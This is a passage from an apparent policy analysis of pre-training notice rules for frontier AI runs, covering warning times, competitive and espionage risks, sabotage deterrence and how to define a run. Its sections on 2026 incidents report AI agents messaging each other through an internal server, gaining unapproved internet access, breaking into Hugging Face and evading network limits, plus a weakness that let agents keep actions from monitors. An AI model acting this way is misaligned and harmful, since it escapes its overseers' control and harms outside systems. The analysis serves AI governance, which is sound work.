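A foreign government would learn from the minimal notice that Company A planned a very large run in March. If satellites then showed one of the country's data centers going to full power, the government would have a likely explanation. It could not work out when the run would end. Even if it guessed the chips and their efficiency correctly, the range of possible sizes would mean the run could last anywhere from 14 to 145 days, so the model might be ready any time from mid-March to late July.

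A reader could use the full notice to estimate the model's size at 2.1 trillion parameters and check that the dates, chips and total agree. Testers could book staff from 12 May, and anyone could see that the company was unlikely to release the model before 23 June if it kept to its testing plan. The statements on capability and security would be harder to check, and would mainly give officials something to compare with the results later.

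Adding the end date to the minimal notice would give testers much of the benefit of a more detailed one, because they could plan their work without knowing anything about the data or the design. It would reveal only a little more about the hardware, since a run of that class lasting 72 days at 40% of peak could use anywhere from 40,000 to 400,000 H100s.

### Would notice lead to licensing?

Companies that oppose licensing have good reason to be wary of notices, which come before approval on Belfield's path and just before negotiations on a ban in MIRI's hypothetical sequence. Notice might also lead to licensing because a regulator that knew about a dangerous run and let it go ahead would get some of the blame, and would probably ask for the power to stop the next one.

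Supporters can answer that launch notification never turned into a requirement to get permission. After 38 years, neither Washington nor Moscow can veto the other's missile tests. Private rocket companies do need licences from their own governments, but that requirement did not grow out of notification. American law has required licences since 1984, four years before the launch agreement and 18 years before the Hague Code.

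This answer works better between states than within one. Russia has no authority over American missile tests, so it can't turn notification into licensing. A government that receives notices from its own companies can pass laws restricting them. An international agency would be somewhere in between, with only the powers its members gave it.

For companies, recent American experience is more relevant than the missile record. The Commerce Department's 2024 survey collected training plans, and no licensing system followed before the order behind the survey was revoked. Then in 2026, without any general rule on notice before training, the Trump administration set up what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system for advanced models. Officials used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release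 of GPT-5.6. These restrictions applied to releases, not training, but they suggest that a government alarmed by what models can do will seek approval powers whether or not it has been receiving notices.

A notice rule could partly protect against this by guaranteeing that a developer may start on the announced date even if no one has replied, and by sending the notices to an office that cannot grant or refuse licences. A later legislature could remove both protections, but would have to do so openly.

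## What would governments gain from knowing before rather than after?

In the example of a 72-day run, a notice sent 30 days before training starts would arrive about six weeks earlier than a report triggered by the run passing 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra weeks would help most with work that has to be finished before training starts, such as checking the training data and the site's security. They would help less with preparing for the model's release, because a notice gives the run's size, which is an uncertain guide to what the model will be able to do. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that a model can cause trouble before release, but a notice alone probably wouldn't have prevented either.

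### The warning time in the example run

In the sample notices, training starts on 1 March 2027 and ends on 12 May. Outside testers then have six weeks, so the developer would release the model no earlier than 23 June. A notice sent 30 days before the start would arrive on 30 January:

30 + 72 = 102 days before training ends

Suppose instead that the rule asks for a report within two weeks of the run passing 10²⁵ FLOP. The example cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run would pass that threshold on its second day:

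10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 125,000 seconds ≈ 1.4 days

72 − 1.4 − 14 ≈ 57 days before training ends

| Report | Date it arrives | Time before training ends | Time before earliest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | 30 January | 102 days | 144 days |
| On the first day | 1 March | 72 days | 114 days |
| Two weeks after passing 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 March | 57 days | 99 days |
| 15 days after the end | 27 May | None | 27 days |

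A report filed after the training run ends gives governments no warning while the model is being trained. It would still arrive almost four weeks before release if the developer kept to its testing plan, but a developer that skipped outside testing could release its model before the report was due.

For any very large run, the 30-day notice arrives about 45 days before the threshold report: the 30 days before the start, the day or so it takes to pass the threshold and the two weeks allowed for filing. The training time left when the threshold report arrives varies much more. On all 760,000 chips of the largest site of May 2026, the same run would take 19 days, so the threshold report would arrive about five days before the end and the early notice 49 days before. For a run the size of GPT-4's on the example cluster, the threshold report could arrive 12 days after training had finished. Early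 notice therefore matters most for runs that are short for their size.

The gain is smaller if the deadline depends on when the developer knows that it will pass the threshold, as the EU's does. A developer that made its estimate 30 days before the start would have to notify the Commission by 13 February, 88 days before the end. A 30-day rule would give the Commission only two more weeks' notice. If the developer made its estimate more than 44 days before the start, the EU's deadline would come first.

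### Who could use the extra weeks?

Testers need to be ready when training ends, so they care about the end date more than the start date. Fifty-seven days is probably enough to move staff from other projects, though not to hire and train new ones. The extra time would help more if they wanted to examine the model during training. In the fuller sample notice, the developer tests the model every two weeks. An outside team that learned of the run on 16 March would miss the first of those tests by a day.

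Some of the work security agencies could do only makes sense before a training run starts. Belfield suggests that national cyber agencies could help to prevent spying on the cluster or sabotage of the training data. If an attacker has planted harmful examples in the data, staff who find them before training starts can delete them. Once the model has trained on those examples, staff may have to go back to an earlier saved copy and repeat the training since then.

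A month isn't long enough for every security improvement, though. Belfield notes that reaching the highest level on RAND's scale would mean restricting access to hardware and software and vetting more staff, which could change how a company works. An agency that wanted to help would have to start long before it was notified of a particular run.

Belfield also expects governments to prepare police, schools, universities and job centres for a new model's release. This is the least convincing use of the extra time. A retraining programme takes months to design, and officials would struggle to choose its content knowing only a date and a number of FLOP. They would learn much more from the first test results, even if those came later. A police unit that deals with online fraud might benefit more, since it could at least avoid scheduling other work for the weeks after release.

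Early notice would let other states raise questions before the developer had committed much money, when changing its plans would cost less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, which was about the size of the example run, at around $500 million. Spread evenly over 72 days, that is about $7 million a day. By the time the threshold report arrived, the developer would have spent more than $100 million and would be less willing to postpone or change the run to reassure a foreign government. It could also refuse before the run started.

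A forecast of the model's abilities is also worth little if the developer files it after training, because nobody can tell whether the developer adjusted it to match the tests. Belfield would hold companies to account by having them state early who will test the model and for how long, so that others could later check whether they had kept their word. After a few years, an agency would also know how often each developer's forecasts had been wrong, which might be as useful as the warning about any single run.

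### Trouble before release

One argument for early reports is that a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Two cases in 2026 support this.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

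| Date | Event | Days since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server | 0 |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend | 14 |
| 11 July | Agents under evaluation break into Hugging Face's systems | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 65 |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 68 |
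| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 70 |

A report due at release would never have arrived, because OpenAI planned no release. A report due 15 days after the end of training would also have been too late if training ended after 26 June. Notice due 30 days before the run in which the first sign appeared would have arrived by 12 April, at least 90 days before the attack.

That notice would have contained little to worry anyone, because the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. An official could not have predicted from it that agents would find a way to exchange messages through an internal server. The rule might not even have applied, because the training was reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A developer could describe this as further work on a model it had already reported.

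By contrast, an OpenAI team saw the messages and the unapproved internet access in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the team's findings were. An incident alert on 26 May would have come 46 days before the attack. That is half as much warning as the advance notice would have given, but officials could have done far more with the alert because it would have described the actual problem.

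In the later case, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the network restrictions in its training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A report at the end of training would have come too late to help, but a notice sent weeks before the run would not have shortened that delay either.

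Early notice could have helped in either case only if someone had used it to inspect OpenAI's safeguards before training began. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and outside experts might have tested that assumption. When METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). However, the reviewers needed OpenAI's cooperation, and a notice would have given them only a deadline.

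The two cases are strong evidence against waiting until release to ask about a model. They are much weaker evidence on whether a report should arrive a month before training or on its first day, since a first-day report would also have come well before the attack on Hugging Face. They also show that governments badly need prompt incident alerts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI disclosed only in late September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer.

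### Does planned size predict what a model can do?

A government that receives a notice has to guess the model's abilities, and the shortest version of a notice contains little relevant information except the planned size of the training run. Size can be misleading, since GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding, even though its training run was probably smaller.

Epoch AI attributes the difference to a change in how developers divide computation between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In post-training, the developer improves it with more specialised data and tasks. Most language models used to receive about 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found post-training methods that taught models to reason through a problem at length. These methods let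 them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computation.

In Epoch AI's round-figure example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Anyone comparing notices of the two runs would have expected the cheaper model to be much weaker. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate, because it comes from limited data and varies with the test.

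The same analysis predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to expand post-training, and it apparently did. GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra then led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In this case, a notice of the run's planned size would have been a fair warning of the model's general capability. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also puts Astra three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so OpenAI's largest run did not produce the strongest model for every kind of work.

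In broader studies, compute matters more to performance than GPT-5 alone would suggest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

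Their result is less reassuring for an agency judging a single notice. The compute behind the top models in the data grew nearly 5,000-fold, so differences in size were bound to outweigh most other differences. An agency would usually compare a new run with one perhaps five times smaller. After allowing for the developer and the release period, Mertens and colleagues still found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range, so a better method could easily matter more than a fivefold increase in size. Their data also end in March 2025, before GPT-5.

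An agency might do better to estimate the highest score a model could reach than its most likely score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates such ceilings from pre-training compute, using thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. It sets the ceilings using older models and checks them against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within 2% of the predicted share. In mathematics, however, the ceiling kept rising, so a forecast from older models would have been too low. The agency could use this method only if the notice gave pre-training compute separately from the total.

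Even a good estimate of the finished model would leave out how people run it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more computation per question. These figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a run far below either common threshold could produce a model that worried governments. *The Closing Window* makes the related point that training thresholds work only as long as models below them stay harmless.

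The attack on Hugging Face fits this concern, because its main cause was agents that used unusually large amounts of reasoning and pooled their work. Notice of the training run would not have shown how long the agents would later reason or how many would work together. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report a model's scores when it is run with several different amounts of computation, because a single score may not show what a well-funded user could achieve. These tests require a finished or at least partly trained model, so a report after training could include the results but a notice before training could not. Unless governments required both the notice and the report, they would have to give up this information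 about the model to gain time to prepare.

The final training run also leaves out most of a developer's work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws this conclusion from companies' spending on R&D compute, most of which goes to experiments and other research. A new method may appear in small experiments that no notice rule covers, and the agency would first see its effects in the finished model.

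The planned size is still useful despite these limits. Ansari sees training thresholds as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that is a reasonable use for a notice. Testers can use it to learn which model to expect and when, but the police or a foreign ministry can't use it to judge how dangerous that model will be.

### Could any agency act on the warning?

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than most, but the AI Act doesn't require companies to get the office's approval before starting a training run. An official alarmed by a notice could immediately ask questions and prepare to test the model, but could not order the company to delay the run solely because of its size.

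The United States no longer has a federal instruction to collect training plans, and President Trump said in September 2026 that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". An American official who received an early warning would mostly have to persuade the developer to act. That might sometimes work, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, as the Los Angeles Times reported, and OpenAI has halted training after incidents. But the company would have to agree that there was a problem.

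Staff may be as scarce as legal powers. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies nearly 60 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP a year between 2027 and 2030. If each model took one team six weeks to test, testing them all would require six to seven teams working all year. Early notices would show the agency which runs were due to end in the same month, so it could spread the work or borrow testers from elsewhere. With only two teams, it would still have to leave most models untested, but it would have several more weeks to choose which ones to test.

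## What would a notice give away to competitors and rival states?

Competitors could learn from a notice roughly when a developer's next model might come out, and they might bring forward their own releases to beat it. The notice would also help them estimate the model's cost and ability. A rival state would learn when, and perhaps where, a valuable run takes place, which could help it steal the model or sabotage the training. But a state that knows about a run is less likely to mistake it for something worse. Most of the risk comes from exact dates and named sites, and a rule could restrict who sees those without reducing the warning much.

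### What a competitor could work out

Belfield expects companies to be wary of publishing training dates, because competitors could infer the release date and change their own plans to beat it. How much they could infer depends on what else the notice contains. The table shows how this varies for the example run, assuming a start on 1 March 2027 and chips working at 30–50% of their peak speed.

| What the competitor knows | Length of the run | Likely finish |
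|---|---|---|
| Start date only | Up to about 8.6 months | March to mid-November |
| Start date, 200,000 H100s, total between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP | 12 to 193 days | 13 March to 10 September |
| Start date, 200,000 H100s, total within 30% of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 41 to 125 days | 11 April to 4 July |
| Start date, 200,000 H100s, exact total | 58 to 96 days | 28 April to 5 June |
| Start date and end date | 72 days | 12 May |

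A competitor would learn little from the start date alone, because the run could last for months. Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest run worth doing is 8.6 months. A competitor that also knew the size of the cluster would still have to guess the total computation, perhaps from the developer's last model. If it knew the exact total as well, it could narrow the finish to a 38-day period and, allowing six weeks for outside testing, expect the release between 9 June and 17 July. A competitor that trains on the same chips could estimate the dates more precisely, because it knows from its own runs how busy it can keep them.

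The total would also help a competitor estimate the developer's costs. Training on 200,000 chips for 72 days takes about 346 million chip-hours, which would cost about $690 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. If the notice also gave the amount of data, a competitor could work out the model's size. Larger models generally cost more to run, so the size would give the competitor some idea of how cheaply the developer could sell access.

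The name of the site would show who supplies the chips and the power. A competitor negotiating with the same supplier would know that 200,000 chips were in use until 12 May and might become available afterwards. A description of the training data could provide evidence for lawsuits. Belfield mentions allegations that companies keep quiet about their data partly because it includes copyrighted material.

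The most worrying response for the public would be a rushed release. Suppose a competitor with a nearly finished model learns that Company A is unlikely to release before 23 June. It might cut two weeks from its own testing to come out first, so a notice meant to improve testing at one company would reduce it at another. The same notice could also calm a competitor that had feared an April release. It is hard to know which response would be more common.

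In his AI newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a mathematical model of racing in which quick news about a rival has similarly mixed effects. A firm is more willing to stop first if its rival will hear about it quickly and may stop too. But quick news also means that a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Prompt notices might therefore fail to slow a race even between firms that would both prefer to slow down.

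### Do companies keep this information secret?

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the total computation used in training. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out this figure, the hardware and the size of the model, citing competition and safety. Meta, however, published the total for Llama 3.1, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when it released the model in 2024.

Developers also announce runs when it suits them. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model, without giving a size or an end date. That July Elon Musk announced that xAI had started training in Memphis on 100,000 H100s, and said this would help it train the world's most powerful AI by December. The model, Grok 3, came out the following February. A competitor that had planned around December would have been wrong by about two months, even though the date came from the head of the company. A notice rule, though, would take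 away a developer's choice of when to announce a run.

Industry comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports show that companies cared about confidentiality, but contain little about dates. The department itself called the information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) used similar words and asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The technology trade associations CCIA and SIIA also raised this exemption, in *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) and *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024), respectively.

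None of the three groups singled out start dates as sensitive or asked Commerce to stop collecting plans in advance. The reports would also have covered security measures and safety test results, which may have worried companies more than start dates did.

Much of the concern was about how Commerce would handle the reports. Companies were to start the reporting process by sending an email. SIIA objected that sending an encrypted attachment and its password in separate emails creates a serious risk if an attacker can read the inbox. It cited recent breaches of government-held data and wanted an isolated system with strict limits on access. An international agency would be an even more attractive target, because one break-in could expose the plans of developers in several countries.

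All three groups also wanted less frequent reports, mainly to save work. CCIA and SIIA suggested one or two a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested one. Yearly reports could give much less warning. If a company reported each January on the next six months, a 72-day run that started on 1 September would not be reported until the following January, two months after it finished. Reporting twice a year would close this gap, except for runs that a company planned and started between reports.

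### Telling a government and telling a competitor

Companies that privately tell each other their costs or release dates risk breaking competition law, because they could use the information to avoid competing. Belfield argues that the same information should raise no such concern if companies publish it or give it to a government. When competitors need to exchange sensitive details, for example about security, he suggests they share only what is necessary or go through a third party or a government.

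This is convincing for a confidential notice to a government. It is less clear-cut for a published one, because competitors can also coordinate through public statements. In 2016 fourteen container-shipping lines promised the European Commission to change how they announced planned price rises, after it raised concerns that the announcements helped them raise prices together. AI developers would be announcing training dates rather than prices, and a company that publishes them because the law requires it would have a good defence. Still, an agency that pooled notices would be wise not to show one developer's plans to another.

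Confidentiality is harder to enforce when notices go to foreign governments. A government that received the dates of a foreign developer's training run could pass them to a company at home, and the developer might never find out. A developer that notifies a rival state may therefore, in effect, be notifying that state's companies too.

### How a notice could help spies and saboteurs

A thief who wants a finished model has to wait until training ends. In the example, a state that knew the end date could time an intrusion for mid-May, when the parameters would be complete but the public release would still be weeks away. A saboteur might care more about the weeks before training starts, when they could plant harmful examples in the data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists such "model poisoning" as a possible form of sabotage, along with cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, destroying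 data centers or chip supply chains.

Belfield accepts that naming the cluster could increase the risk of a cyberattack, but thinks the locations of large runs will become increasingly obvious anyway. Satellite images can reveal gas turbines and connections to power plants, and he thinks a one-gigawatt cluster is too big to be the best choice for anything but training. The last point is doubtful, because operators can divide a big site between training and serving customers. An attacker could still learn from a notice which of several known sites to target, and when.

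An attack might only delay a training run. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher, points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy. If sabotage spoiled ten days of the example run before anyone noticed, the developer would lose those days and about $96 million, at $2 an hour for each chip. Physical damage can be limited too. The essay says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit.

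### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the possibility of sabotage could help keep the peace, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Its argument is that a state with sole control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals could not rely on its promises. They would try to disable the project before it succeeded, and each state would know this and have reason not to try for sole control.

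In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think such threats are realistic because the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a dangerous project in advance rather than retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence, so rivals need to see enough of each other's work to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual visibility and vulnerability are safer than a secret race behind heavy defences.

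Notices could help prevent mistaken sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of Washington seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. American officials might then order sabotage needlessly. An honest notice, or the absence of one for those chips, would give them another explanation to consider first.

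The end date could have the opposite effect. For a rival government that fears any model that powerful, the notice would confirm the fear. If that government learned on 30 January that the run would finish on 12 May, it would have 102 days to stop the model from being completed. As the date approached, waiting for better intelligence would seem riskier.

A state that expects sabotage also has a strong reason to leave out its most important run, so notices would be least reliable between the governments that took that threat most seriously. AI Frontiers warns that states might spread false information to look less advanced than they are, and that observing a rival closely can also be a way to steal its methods.

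Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that threatening sabotage would give states leverage to demand openness. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state first needs that openness to know when the other side has crossed the line. Notices could partly solve this if states had already agreed to exchange them for another reason, such as preparing testers. But they would not reveal AI systems designing their successors without human help, the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. That work may begin long after the announced run, on other chips.

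Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* attributes the success of nuclear deterrence partly to a clear red line and a clear view of incoming missiles. A notice would clearly show when training begins, but neither side would treat the start of an ordinary run as the red line.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that rely less on sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt. Notices fit these approaches better because they would serve as reassurance, and a country whose AI industry could withstand an attack would risk less by sending them.

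### Ways to reveal less

Reporting total compute in bands is probably the protection that least reduces a notice's usefulness. A band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP leaves a competitor's cost estimate uncertain by a factor of ten, but still shows governments that the run is above the threshold. Testers lose little if the developer gives them an end date separately. But officials could no longer closely check the total against the chips and dates. The highest bands also hide less, because only one or two companies may be able to afford runs that large.

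Announcing a window instead of an exact start date need not shorten the warning. Suppose a developer will start training on 1 March 2027 but announces only that it will start in the first quarter, and the rule requires notice 30 days before the window opens. The notice would arrive by 2 December 2026, 89 days before training starts. Commerce's proposal worked similarly, since a company would first have reported only that it planned a run within six months and then answered detailed questions within 30 days. A vague end date would be a bigger problem, because testers who knew only that training would finish in May might have to keep a team free for the whole month.

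A notice that named the country but not the site would hide the supplier and give an attacker less help. The 1988 launch agreement protects submarines in much the same way. If a country had only one sufficiently large site, however, naming the country would reveal the location. Withholding the site would also mean that a rival that saw a data center go to full power could not tell whether this was the training run described in the notice. The home government could still receive the exact location to help protect the site.

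Telling only the home government protects companies better and still gives that government early warning. The US Commerce Department planned to collect reports this way, under a law that forbids disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy is contrary to national defence. Other states would get no warning, so the notice could not correct their misunderstandings or help their testers prepare. They might also suspect the home government of protecting its own company's lead.

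As a compromise, the home government could receive the notice early and pass it on to other states later. If it passed the notice on during the first day of the example run, other states would receive it 30 days after the home government did, but still well before training ended. A foreign competitor that obtained the notice through a leak would also get it 30 days later. The delay does relatively little harm if the home government's own staff do most of the early work on security and testing, but it leaves other states less time to object before the developer has spent much money.

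A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its full notice before training and release the text afterwards. Anyone could then check that the developer had not rewritten its forecasts to match the results. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing to competitors, but it would give testers and governments no useful warning.

### Would a report after training avoid the problem?

A report filed after training ends can't help anyone sabotage that run, because it is already over. It avoids giving competitors early warning of the release only if the filing deadline is late enough. A competitor that saw a report filed 15 days after the example run would have almost four weeks before the earliest expected release.

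Delaying the notice until after a run would only postpone the disclosure of its cost and capability, and the final figures would be more exact than the planned ones. The location would remain sensitive, because the developer might use the same site for its next run and thieves could look there for a finished model to copy. Competitors could also use the dates of past runs to predict future ones. If a developer reported runs that ended in February, June and October, a competitor would have good reason to expect another to end the next February.

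An agency would therefore need to store reports securely and limit access to them, whether they came early or late. It could publish late reports more freely once the model was on sale, since the release date would no longer be secret.

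## What happens to a notice when the plan for the run changes?

A notice can stay valid through most changes of plan if the developer updates it. A workable rule would require the developer to amend the notice when the run's dates, size or site moved outside stated limits, and to report the actual figures when the run ended. The rule would also need to define a single run, because developers stop and restart training, add new stages and sometimes move to other chips.

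Large changes were common in 2026. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August and stopped training again for 11 days in September, and Anthropic moved the start of its next model from November to January. Requiring a message for every small change would give the agency far more than it could read, but without any limits a developer could send one vague notice that covered anything it might do.

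### What counts as one run?

Developers train a large model in stages. They start with pre-training, then usually add reinforcement learning on practice tasks. Months later they may train the finished model further on new data. Throughout, engineers save copies of the parameters so that, if a failure occurs, they lose only the work done since the last copy.

Training runs routinely restart from saved copies of the model. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training on about 16,000 chips. Staff had planned 47 of them, some for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. Software handled nearly all of these, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. If every restart counted as a new run, Meta would have had to announce almost nine runs a day.

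A better test is whether the parameters carry over. For notification, a single run could mean all the computation that goes into one model's parameters, from the first training step until the developer stops changing them, however many pauses, stages or clusters that involves. This is close to the European Commission's view that a model stays the same model throughout its development. It would settle most of the difficult cases:

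- A restart from a saved copy continues the same run.
- Reinforcement learning belongs to the same run as the pre-training before it, and the total includes the computation the model uses for its practice attempts.
- Ten experiments of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that each start from new parameters are ten small runs. Ten jobs of that size that each start from the previous job's parameters are one run of 2 × 10²⁶.
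- Several versions of one model can share a notice. If a developer spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pre-training and 10²⁶ on each of three versions, the chips perform 8 × 10²⁶ in all. Adding up the three versions' separate totals would give 18 × 10²⁶, because it counts the pre-training three times.

Further training of a finished model is harder to handle, because under this definition a run might never end. Some of the training that OpenAI held back in 2026 was for "future versions of Astra" (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A developer that kept improving one model for three years might never have to send a second notice. The agency could avoid this by treating the run as over once the developer releases the model or files a closing report. Any later training of more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP would then need its own notice.

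Other rules may come to depend on the same end date. Anthropic will test a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include speed limits of this kind. He proposes a wait of about 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a developer added more reinforcement learning in the third week of such a wait, someone would have to decide whether the wait started over.

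### Crossing a threshold without planning to

Suppose a notice rule applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer plans a run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is still improving at the planned end, so staff train it for a fifth longer, bringing the total to 8.4 × 10²⁵. They then add 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning and finish at 1.04 × 10²⁶. The developer had not planned to cross the threshold, so it could not have sent a notice before the run started.

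Repeated work can also raise the count. If a fault spoiled ten days of the example run and engineers restarted from an earlier copy, the chips would perform an extra 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the spoiled work would remain in the finished model, so the developer could reasonably leave it out of the model's total. But the compute provider's records would include it, and the difference might look like concealment, so the closing report should list repeated work separately.

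The agency could catch some runs that cross the threshold by accident if it required notice a little below it. If forecasts are accurate to within 30%, as the EU requires, a run planned at 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could reach 10²⁶. Requiring notice from that level would cover ordinary estimation errors, though the agency would also receive notices for some runs that never reached 10²⁶. The lower threshold would not cover the developer in the example, which planned a smaller run and then extended it. That developer would have to notify the agency as soon as its forecast passed 10²⁶, and it could keep training in the meantime.

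### Changes of plan in 2026

OpenAI's summer pause affected runs differently. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while smaller training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

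These statements don't make clear whether the large run had already begun. OpenAI described it as "planned" in August, which suggests a late start, but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run, which suggests an interruption. An agency that held a notice with a start date would have known whether the run had started late or been interrupted.

OpenAI also reviewed its research computations individually, and kept many of those for Astra paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. A general message that the company had "paused training" would have been true of only some runs, so an amendment needs to name the run it applies to.

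According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after 11 days. The Straits Times reported that the company announced this on 23 October, so for 22 days anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the training was still paused.

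After its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused the reinforcement-learning environments it considered higher-risk. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A developer can pause some of them and continue the run with other tasks, so the dates and size in a notice might stay correct even though the training content had changed.

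Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model until at least January 2027. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to improve the model's alignment and set up computing systems that better protect its parameters. Small-scale research continues, and Anthropic may postpone the start again in January if the protections aren't ready.

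Press reports on the delay were easy to misread. NDTV's headline was *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, but the share prospectus the article covered described a delay to pre-training.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company postponed anything. A notice sent in October and an amendment sent in November would have left a dated record. But that record would still have relied on Anthropic's own statements, and a developer that wanted to look careful could announce an unrealistically early start and then "delay" it.

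GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI changed its plans after training. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A notice of the run's dates and size would have remained accurate, but any release date in it would have been wrong. The simplest rule would be to leave release plans out of notices. The agency might still want to know if a company was keeping a powerful model for internal use, since a model OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The developer could state the model's intended use in the closing report and send one more message if that changed.

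### An illustrative rule for changes

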